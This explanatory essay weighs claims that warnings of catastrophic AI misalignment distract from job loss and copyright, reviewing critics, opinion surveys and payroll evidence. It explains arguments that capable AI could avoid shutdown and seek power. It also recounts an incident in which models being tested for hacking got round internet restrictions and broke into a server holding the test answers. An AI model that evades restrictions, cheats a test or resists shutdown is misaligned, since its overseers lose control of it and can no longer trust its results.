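# Is catastrophic AI misalignment a distraction from job loss and copyright? The argument and the evidence on public and expert priorities

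## What is being compared, and what does "distraction" mean?

Researchers, campaigners, companies and governments disagree about which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) deserve attention first. Some are most worried that people will lose control of very capable AI systems, with results as bad as human extinction. Others point to harms that have already begun or may arrive within a few years, chiefly the loss of jobs and the use of writers' and artists' work to train AI without permission. Some critics add that warnings of extinction draw attention and money away from people who need help now.

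Researchers were having this argument in the 2010s, but it became widely known through the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, and it does not mention jobs or copyright. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that the world must also deal with the harms people already feel, but critics still called the statement a diversion.

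### Misalignment, and how it could become catastrophic

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research for policymakers, has a small example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game, and all through training the coin sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced identical behaviour, so nobody could have told from the scores which of the two the agent had learned. (A "goal" here is just what the agent's behaviour reliably brings about. The word implies nothing about wishes or feelings.)

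A missed coin hurts nobody. The best-known account of how something similar could end in disaster comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a study he wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It has six steps, all by the year 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans with a fairly accurate picture of what power over people would let them do.
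2. Companies and states have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that sometimes do, yet still look attractive enough to release.
4. Some released systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
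6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Steps 3 and 4 rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful whatever the final goal is. A system that is switched off cannot finish its task, and most tasks go better with more money and computers. So a capable planner would have a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources even if nobody had designed it to. The coin agent could do neither. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for loss of control: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must have a tendency to do so, and people must have deployed it with enough access to cause harm.

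Carlsmith makes each step conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the whole chain is the product of six numbers. Modest disagreements about the steps therefore produce large disagreements about the outcome. The result is just under 5% if every step is given 60%, and 26% if every step is given 80%. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5% in 2021, and he raised it to more than 10% a year later.

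*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs another version of the argument, with an extra step in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Carlsmith relies much less on that step, so refuting runaway self-improvement is not enough to answer his argument.

Catastrophic misalignment is misalignment that leads to mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, from misalignment or any other cause. The two overlap but are not the same. If a misaligned system killed millions and humanity recovered, that would be catastrophic misalignment but not an existential catastrophe. A terrorist who used an obedient AI system to design a plague that wiped out humanity would cause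 an existential catastrophe without any misalignment. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve "existential" for extinction, but they found that writers on both sides use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably.

### Job loss and unlicensed training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies include tasks that AI could take over or help with. Economists disagree about whether AI will reduce overall employment or mostly change what people do at work.

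The copyright complaint is about training data. Developers train AI systems on enormous collections of text, pictures and music, much of it under copyright. Many writers, artists and publishers object that companies copied their work without permission or payment and now sell products that compete with it. Developers commonly reply that the law allows copying for training.

Job loss and copyright are both usually labelled "near-term harms", but the term is loose. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that people who contrast near-term with long-term issues may be talking about any of four things: how advanced the AI is, when the effects arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Job loss does not fit neatly into either category. Some of it may be happening today, but the mass unemployment that some economists fear depends on AI that outperforms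 people at nearly everything, which is close to the forecast in Carlsmith's first step.

### Five claims that people run together

People who call AI catastrophe a distraction may mean that it is improbable, that it is too distant to be urgent, that it is real but a lower priority than other problems, that talking about it harms work on those problems, or that talking about it benefits AI companies. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

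People do make several of these arguments separately in real debate. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, an American show with many guests from technology. Among the guests who played down existential risk, five argued that other catastrophic threats outrank it, four that fear of doom causes harmful restrictions and crowds out real concerns, two that claims of doom are invalid speculation, and two that the danger is too far off. These numbers are tiny, and podcast guests don't represent the public, but the arguments were distinct enough for the paper to list them separately.

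Suppose Ruth, a software engineer, thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in many millions. If she thought it likelier, she would drop everything else, since in her view it would come within a decade. She sees no sign that the warnings hurt other causes or help any company. Her view depends on how AI systems behave and how well people can control them, so experiments bear on it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development. The studies covered models only up to mid-2025, and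 none was realistic enough for the reviewers to trust that its results would hold outside the experiment. A sufficiently realistic study of the most dangerous properties may never exist, because no responsible researcher would run it, so the thin evidence supports Ruth's view less than she might like.

She would do better with Thorstad's argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Thorstad, a philosopher, grants that power is useful for many goals. Money is too, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other things. The argument for catastrophe depends on the much stronger claim that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds no good defence of it. He also asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This is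 weaker support, because a model's answer in conversation is not a measure of what it does during a task. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to rely on tests of behaviour over a model's reports about itself.

Tomas, a retired civil servant, expects AI to escape human control in about a century. He considers this the gravest problem there is and doesn't object to the warnings or to who gains from them. But he would leave the work to later generations, who will know more. Testing his view requires forecasts of AI progress and an estimate of how long a remedy would take, since a danger twenty years off is urgent if the defence takes twenty-five years to build. On progress, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe a dispute that went wrong on the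 question of urgency. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, although Bostrom's argument had never depended on its arriving soon.

Priya, a nurse, puts the chance of catastrophe within twenty years at 2% and takes that seriously. She is happy for others to talk about it and doesn't suspect any company of profiting from the discussion. She ranks job loss first because she thinks it is nearly certain. Better estimates of how likely and how large each harm is could change her mind, but might not, because a ranking also depends on values, such as whether we owe more to people alive today than to future generations, or most to those who are worst off. Two people with identical forecasts can therefore rank the problems differently without contradicting themselves.

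Owen, who works for a trade union, believes that catastrophe is likely, near and worse than anything else, and he does not think companies benefit from the warnings. But he has watched a parliamentary committee spend its only AI hearing of the year on extinction and never get to layoffs. He is describing crowding out, in which a gain in attention, money or law-making for one problem causes a loss for another. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the worry as competition for finite talent, funding and attention. A problem's shrinking share of attention does not prove crowding out. If newspapers go from 100 stories about AI to 200, and those about jobs rise from 60 to 80, the share about jobs falls from 60% to 40% even though there are 20 more of them. Two trends occurring together do not prove it either. Swoboda and colleagues point out that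 the success of ChatGPT could by itself explain both the rush of investment in AI and the growing fear of it. Showing crowding out requires an estimate of what would have happened without the warnings.

An experiment can do that for part of the question. The distraction hypothesis is that warnings of catastrophe lower concern about near-term harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested it on 10,800 people by showing some of them alarming headlines. The full distraction argument also concludes that people should talk about catastrophe less. Owen need not accept that conclusion, because if he is right about the danger, the warnings may be worth giving even if layoffs get less attention. The conclusion also requires that catastrophe be improbable, distant or less important, which is why people so often make that claim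 alongside the claim that the warnings distract.

Leila, a financial journalist, thinks AI companies like talk of catastrophe because a product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to invest in, and because rules for future systems don't restrict present ones. She also thinks the danger is real, close and more important than any other, and that the warnings haven't harmed any other cause. Lobbying records, internal company documents and a list of the rules each firm supported or fought would help test her claim about the companies. Swoboda and colleagues are sceptical of that claim, partly because a company that frightens the public invites regulation. Even proof that companies profit from the warnings would not change the probability of catastrophe.

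### Three ways to ask the public

Surveys on these issues can seem to contradict one another when they have only asked different questions. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people whether they worry that AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, and 70 say yes. That 70% measures prompted concern, the share of people who say they are worried when a pollster names the risk. People can say yes without giving anything up, and the same person can be worried about twenty other things.

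The pollster then asks the same people, without offering a list, which problem facing the country matters most, and 5 name AI catastrophe. This question measures salience, which is how high an issue ranks when people say which issues matter most to them. The other 65 who were worried still are, but they named other problems, such as rents or hospitals. They might have answered differently if asked about the most important problem with AI.

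A forced choice makes people pick one risk or priority over another. Suppose 60 of the 100 people choose job loss as the more serious danger and 40 choose catastrophe. Only 30 people in the group were unworried about catastrophe, so at least half of those who chose job loss had said they worry about catastrophe too. A forced choice shows which danger people rank higher, but not how much they worry about either. A group could split 60 to 40 whether its members were terrified of both dangers or hardly cared about them.

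A newspaper could truthfully report that seven in ten people in this one group fear an AI catastrophe, that only one in twenty puts it first, or that most think job loss is more serious. Wording also matters within each kind of question. Hoes and Gilardi first used a single measure of what AI might cause, realised that it could be mixing likelihood with severity, and then asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. A person can consistently answer "very unlikely" and "enormous". Showing that the public dismisses catastrophic risk would require low prompted concern, or low answers on likelihood or severity. The 5 in 100 who put it first on the open question don't show this, because job loss from AI might also get only 5 on that question.

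## Who calls catastrophic risk a distraction, and why?

People were making the distraction argument six years before ChatGPT. Crawford and Calo (2016), who had helped organise White House workshops on AI that year, warned in *Nature* that fears about AI's future were drawing researchers away from "the real risks of deployed systems". They complained that there was no agreed way to measure how AI was affecting people in hospitals and courtrooms.

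One of their examples was software that judges used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. ProPublica, an American news organisation, had found it almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones. Another was a system that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications and advised doctors to send those with asthma home, although they were at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in its records of people who had needed further care. The system learned from those records that patients with asthma were safe.

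Crawford and Calo didn't argue that a machine takeover was impossible. They also didn't measure how much research time or money went to the idea, so their claim that it was a distraction was an informed impression. They mentioned employment only in passing and didn't discuss copyright.

A few years later, some scholars even counted job loss among the overblown stories. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews from 2020 with 25 academics who study AI and its future. The academics complained that the usual stories about AI, including robots taking our jobs and superintelligent machines taking over, distract and mislead the public. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied these scholars' opinions of the stories, not the stories themselves.

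### 2023: jobs and copyright join the list

The argument reached a much larger audience in 2023. In March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Geoffrey Hinton then left Google to speak more freely about the dangers, and the one-sentence statement on extinction followed on 30 May. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton by urging people to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". A *Nature* editorial soon told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering". Price and Connelly (2023) called that judgement irresponsible in *Nature and the Machines*.

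Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to the extinction statement on the day it came out, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They accepted that a future system might wipe out humanity. But they argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger depended on another big scientific advance, as Lazar and colleagues suspected, then the harms AI was already doing were more urgent, and people could start reducing them straight away. Their case for putting present harms first assumes that work on a defence against future systems can wait.

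In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued more fully that extinction is very unlikely. They wrote that one species usually wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI does none of these. AI depends on people to mine its metals, build its power stations and make its chips, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep us alive. That would change only if machines ran the whole supply chain, and people would have many chances to intervene before then.

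The argument depends on people using those chances, but a company that makes money from each step towards automation may not want to stop. It also covers only extinction. A system that needed human workers could still take lasting control of them, which would be catastrophic misalignment even if nobody died.

Richards and colleagues then argued that making extinction a global priority would take attention from other problems, including AI's effect on workers. They reasoned that governments can pass only so many laws in a year, and that researchers and the public can attend to only so many problems. They based this crowding-out claim on limits of time and money, and gave no example of a law or a grant that anyone had lost.

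By then other critics had brought creative work into the argument. In their reply to the March open letter, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors accused its signatories of ignoring the exploitation of workers and data theft on a huge scale. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna went further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They wrote that AI companies had stolen their training data from artists and authors, and that employers were laying people off and then rehiring them at lower pay to correct the machines' output. They linked this to the strikes by Hollywood's writers and actors. The unions were bargaining with film studios over contracts, and the link to the complaint about extinction talk was Hanna and Bender's own.

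Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for showing that face-recognition software makes more mistakes with darker-skinned women, took a similar position. *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (Buolamwini, 2023) began with people whom AI systems wrongly identify as criminal suspects. She objected that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". In The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023), she sided with protesting artists and writers and asked how people would learn a profession if AI took over beginners' simple tasks.

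The list probably grew because the technology had changed. Most of the systems that worried Crawford and Calo sorted people into groups, such as likely reoffenders or bad credit risks. ChatGPT and the image generators produced the kind of work that writers and illustrators sell, after training on examples of it.

Some later critics put other problems ahead of jobs and copyright. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, and cites events up to August 2025. They say that they take long-term risks seriously, but the present problems they list are discrimination by algorithms, election misinformation, the spread of data centres and the working conditions of people who train AI. They mainly object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, because the result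 outweighs any harm to people alive today, regardless of how good the evidence for the 1% is.

### September 2026: a resignation and a call to slow down

The dispute intensified again in early September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

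Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system. His post had 37 million views by the time Marcus (2026) reproduced it in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Merchant (2026) reported in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* that other researchers at both companies publicly agreed and two more AI employees resigned. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

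Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development that month. Axios later reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call. In 2023 critics could say that the companies were warning about the danger while rushing to develop AI. Now the companies were also asking for a slowdown, although none of them had stopped developing it.

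Several critics responded within days, but they disagreed about what was wrong with the warnings. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Ball (2026) thought that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but he was annoyed that journalists had not asked Hubinger where the 10% came from. He also thought that the usual way of telling these stories lets companies avoid responsibility, and gave the example of a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

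When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to an incident in which OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models worked out that a Hugging Face server held the answers to the test, got round the restrictions on their internet access and broke into the server. Ball blamed OpenAI. Citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, he noted that its engineers had turned safeguards off and accidentally left the models a route to the internet. He added that the operators could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention. Coxon might answer that such inattention is part of what worries him.

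The writer Richard Seymour went further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that nothing had gone rogue because OpenAI had set the models to hack and they did. But OpenAI had not meant them to attack another company, so the incident was a small case of misalignment as well as a case of bad security.

Seymour also argues, on philosophical grounds, that a language model no more has goals than a thermostat does. He says researchers call its regular behaviour a "goal" because that helps them predict it, then forget that this was only a description and imagine the goal producing further goals, such as avoiding shutdown. He is right that the word invites this mistake, but the argument for catastrophe doesn't require AI systems to have inner goals. A satnav has no goals in that sense, yet it can plan a route round a closed road. The thermostat comparison therefore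 doesn't settle whether AI systems would plan their way round a shutdown, which is a question for experiments.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI companies, accepted Coxon's account of what people inside them believe, but doubted that those people know much about how the outside world works. Even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, he wrote, he had never seen a good explanation of how it would go on to kill every human. A month later, however, he predicted that AI would lead to deaths and argued that the White House's plans for the industry were too weak, according to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026).

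Branko Marcetic made a different argument in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He thought the debate was missing what AI already does, though he did not dismiss the danger from a future superintelligence. In his most striking example, taken from a CNN report, an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to board the ship. Planes had already taken off when officials discovered the error and called off the operation. Marcetic points out that a war between the US and China could go nuclear.

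That example makes it harder to separate present harms from catastrophic ones. The chatbot was an ordinary product, and it invented the cargo, a familiar kind of mistake that nobody intended. If the mistake had started a nuclear war, the result would have been catastrophic misalignment without any superintelligence.

### Do the warnings work as advertising?

Many of these critics think frightening people helps AI companies. Seymour calls this "criti-hype", a term borrowed from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, joked that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some of your work emails. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering going public at enormous valuations. He thought a warning could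 be sincere and still work as an advertisement.

Seymour, Ball and Marcus also grant that the people giving the warnings mostly believe them. So Coxon doesn't refute the critics by insisting that he wasn't performing a stunt, because their remaining claim is about how the warnings help the companies, regardless of motive.

The most common evidence for that claim is the money AI companies attract. Seymour observes that apocalyptic talk has not hurt Anthropic, and *The extinction pitch*, another printing of his essay, puts the company's value at $965 billion. Marcus says that venture capitalists put in billions more every time someone screams that AI will kill us all. But investors had plenty of other reasons to buy, including products that hundreds of millions of people use. Comparing companies that give such warnings with equally capable ones that don't would test the claim better.

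The most specific evidence is the "system card" OpenAI published for its model GPT-4, a document describing the model's training, failures and safety problems. It included an alarming story about the model's behaviour, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari and other writers later repeated. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI left out the prompts and human help that had made the behaviour possible. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, and *Quanta* suggests that a scary one is better advertising than any they could buy. The omission shows that OpenAI's account was more frightening than the events, but not why OpenAI told the story that way or whether it led to any sales.

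Serazio has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The companies thus seem to be selling convenience in these commercials, which weakens the idea that fear is good advertising, at least for television viewers. It is weaker evidence about investors and governments, the audience most of these critics have in mind.

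Other critics think the benefit is political. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers whose executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with talk of future risks. The tobacco case is convincing because historians know what the cigarette makers decided. Minutes of a similar meeting at an AI company would support Kayser-Bril's argument more strongly than the comparison does.

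Müller and Spielkamp argue that such a strategy would cost the companies nothing if AI stays under control, and that if it doesn't, nobody will be left to care about profits. Swoboda and colleagues object that fear also invites regulation. That regulation could come long before either outcome. Whether warnings have displaced rules on jobs or copyright is a separate question that depends on what governments have done.

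In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport, a computer scientist, wants the companies to stop what he calls "doom trolling". He says they could build useful products without any path to disaster, and should behave like normal consumer businesses. That is good advice if he is right that such a path is avoidable, but otherwise he is asking them to keep quiet about a dangerous side effect. Amodei thinks complaints about messaging miss the point. In remarks that Willison (2026) quoted in August, Amodei said the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

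The standard reply to the marketing claim is that many people who give the warnings have nothing to sell. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, note that more than 100 professors of AI were among those who warned of extinction in May 2023. Hinton left a job at Google, and Coxon left one at Anthropic. The critics have a partial answer. Hanna and Bender say that some university groups take a disproportionate share of their funding from industry, and Marcus estimates that people who warn of doom have raised close to a billion dollars for their own work. Someone whose salary comes from a safety charity does have an interest in the danger being real, but that is different from an interest in selling Claude or ChatGPT.

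The critics' motives can be questioned too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Noema* essay, is a vice president at Google, so anyone who dismisses companies' warnings because of their interests should also dismiss his argument that extinction is very unlikely. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the trap companies face: if they say that AI will soon be vastly more powerful, people ask why they are racing to build it, and almost every version of the pitch sounds suspicious. A company's statements about the danger of its own product are therefore weak evidence in either direction.

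### Who denies the danger, and who ranks it lower?

Critics who all use the word "distraction" can believe very different things about the danger itself.

| Critic | Near-term harms named | View of extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crawford and Calo | Biased policing and sentencing, opaque loan decisions, medical errors | Do not argue either way |
| Lazar and colleagues | Inequality, concentrated power, loss of freedom | Possible, but less urgent |
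| Richards and colleagues | Effects on workers, surveillance, disinformation, military misuse | Possible, but extremely unlikely |
| Hanna and Bender | Layoffs, unpaid use of creative work, wrongful arrests, discrimination | Imaginary |
| Buolamwini | False criminal suspicion, police robots, exploitation of artists and writers | Does not expect it from AI acting alone |
| Müller and Spielkamp | Discrimination, election misinformation, conditions of AI workers | Worth taking seriously, but gets too much attention |
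| Merchant | Job replacement, mass surveillance, automated kill lists | Will not happen |
| Ball | Fraud, child abuse images, breach of artists' copyright, deepfakes | A fantasy |
| Marcus | Concentrated power in AI companies | No need to worry about it by 2030 |
| Marcetic | False military intelligence, deadly targeting errors, damage to students' learning | Worth worrying about, but beside the point |

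Better evidence that AI systems can escape human control ought to worry Ball and Merchant. It might not change Lazar and colleagues' minds, because they already accept the danger is possible and could still think other harms come first.

Political loyalties don't predict who calls catastrophic risk a distraction, either. In the same month as Seymour's and Marcetic's articles, *Jacobin* published Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which presents taking on the AI industry's power as the remedy for both extreme disruption of the labour market and threats to security. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), in *The Nation*, another left-wing American magazine, told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

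Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, says flatly that AI will not exterminate the human race, and he has long accused AI companies of "doom marketing". Yet he thinks the fear of extinction may help the movement against those companies, because people who were already angry about data centres, surveillance and lost jobs were now also hearing that the companies' own staff were frightened. If he is right, the warnings could bring more people into the fight over jobs, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

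## How much harm have job loss and misaligned AI done so far?

People who make the distraction argument usually contrast harm that AI is doing now with harm that is only forecast. This section takes job loss as the present harm, because copyright raises separate legal questions. By the end of 2026, there was evidence on both job loss and misalignment. Economists had more than three years of payroll records to search for job losses, and AI systems had begun to misbehave on the open internet, where real people had to deal with them.

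### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford economists used monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could take over their tasks, then compared workers of different ages.

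They found no widespread job loss. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4%.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The paper's headline figure of 19% compares the two. If young people's jobs in the exposed occupations had grown like the rest, every 100 would have become 110. Instead they became 89, which is 19% fewer than 110. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The economists first reported the pattern in August 2025, when the same calculation gave 15%.

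The 19% is the gap between the number of exposed jobs young workers held and the number they would have held if those jobs had grown as fast as other jobs. It is not the share of young people who lost their jobs. For every 1,000 workers of this age in November 2022, about 570 had exposed jobs and 430 had other jobs. By June 2026, the figures were about 507 and 473, so the total had fallen only to 980. If exposed jobs had grown by 10%, as the other jobs did, there would have been roughly 120 more of them. AI may explain all, some or none of that gap.

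The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers for jobs exposed to AI, mostly without dismissing anyone. Young workers left these jobs less often than before. So the people who lost out are mainly those who never got an offer. They don't appear in redundancy figures, and most of them will never know whether AI played a part.

The best reason to suspect AI is the pattern of losses across occupations. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its chatbot, Claude, to do tasks in a worker's place or to assist the worker. Using these data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers had shrunk in occupations where people mainly used Claude as a replacement, but was flat or rising where they mainly used it as an assistant. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce that pattern. But the data cover one company's chatbot, and what people ask Claude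 to do is only a rough guide to what their employers have automated.

### Why is it hard to blame AI for a lost job?

Suppose an insurance company that used to hire eight graduates a year now hires five. It has bought a chatbot, but it also hired too many people during the pandemic, its loans became more expensive when interest rates rose, and its experienced staff now work from home, where they find it harder to train beginners. Even its managers may not know which of these led it to hire three fewer graduates.

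Economists who compare thousands of firms face the same difficulty. Companies that adopted AI probably already differed from those that didn't, and a company can cut hiring because it expects to automate later. AI can also increase employment in an occupation if it makes the work cheaper and customers then buy much more of it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the main rival explanations for the gap. It barely changed when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump confined to that industry can't explain it. It also remained after they adjusted for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. That measure comes from rate changes before 2020, and the researchers concede it may not capture what happened to office workers in 2022.

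Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation for weak hiring of beginners. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that working from home accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and this weak hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could on the payroll records and still found a link with AI. Both teams were careful, but neither result settles which is right.

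Adjusting for education weakens the finding most. With no adjustments, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of people in each occupation with degrees halved the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what people learn at university, in which case adjusting for degrees removes part of the effect the economists want to measure. They treat the estimates with and without adjustments as a range, which seems fair.

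Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic in 2020, so some later decline was likely anyway. Relative to the least exposed occupations, they gained about 13 points by the middle of that year and have since lost about 30. A return to normal could explain 13 points of that loss, but not the other 17, which left young workers in these jobs below their 2018 and 2019 level. Other researchers, however, have found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT.

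Official statistics give further reason for caution. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only 2.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error that included zero. The payroll sample showed a gap of 13.2 points over the same period. The ADP customers in that sample are larger than the average American firm, and some young people may have found work at small new companies that the sample misses. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tucker, who found a similar pattern by age in government administrative records. The survey comparison also stops in 2024, before much of the widening.

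The headline unemployment rate can't resolve this. It counts people who have no job and are looking for one, so a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop counts as employed. The monthly household survey behind the American rate also includes too few people to reliably track 22-year-olds in particular occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and even a large change in a group that size can leave a national average almost unchanged.

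Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not estimated what AI caused. Their evidence indicates that young people have found it harder to enter some office occupations and that AI is probably part of the reason, though nobody can yet say how large a part. Their data do not support the claim that AI has already destroyed jobs across the whole economy.

### The call-centre puzzle

Chatbots do much the same work as call-centre staff, so job losses from AI should be easy to see in call centres. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts the number of call-centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, the total was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight.

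Call-centre employment is still growing in the Philippines, one of the world's main suppliers of call-centre labour. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reported in June that the country's contact-centre association counted 1.68 million full-time employees, 4% or roughly 65,000 more than before. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the same growth across the wider Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned $40 billion.

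Both can be true, because a worldwide total can fall while one country gains. Companies may be closing call centres in expensive countries and sending the remaining work to Manila, perhaps with AI's help. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour becomes easier to trade between countries when language is less of a barrier. The magazine compared this with an earlier finding that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. If she is right, a call-centre worker in Ohio could lose a job because of AI without a chatbot taking over the calls. A count of automated jobs would leave out that loss, but blaming AI for every closure in Ohio would also give an incomplete picture because it would ignore the new job in Manila.

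The Philippine numbers also need caution, because a trade association has good reason to reassure foreign clients and future recruits. In July, *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reported that the industry's revenue was still rising while its job growth slowed. This could mean that each worker was handling more business with AI's help, but higher prices or a move into better-paid services would produce the same pattern. The Straits Times article identifies entry-level jobs as the weak point, and the American payroll data also show a problem there.

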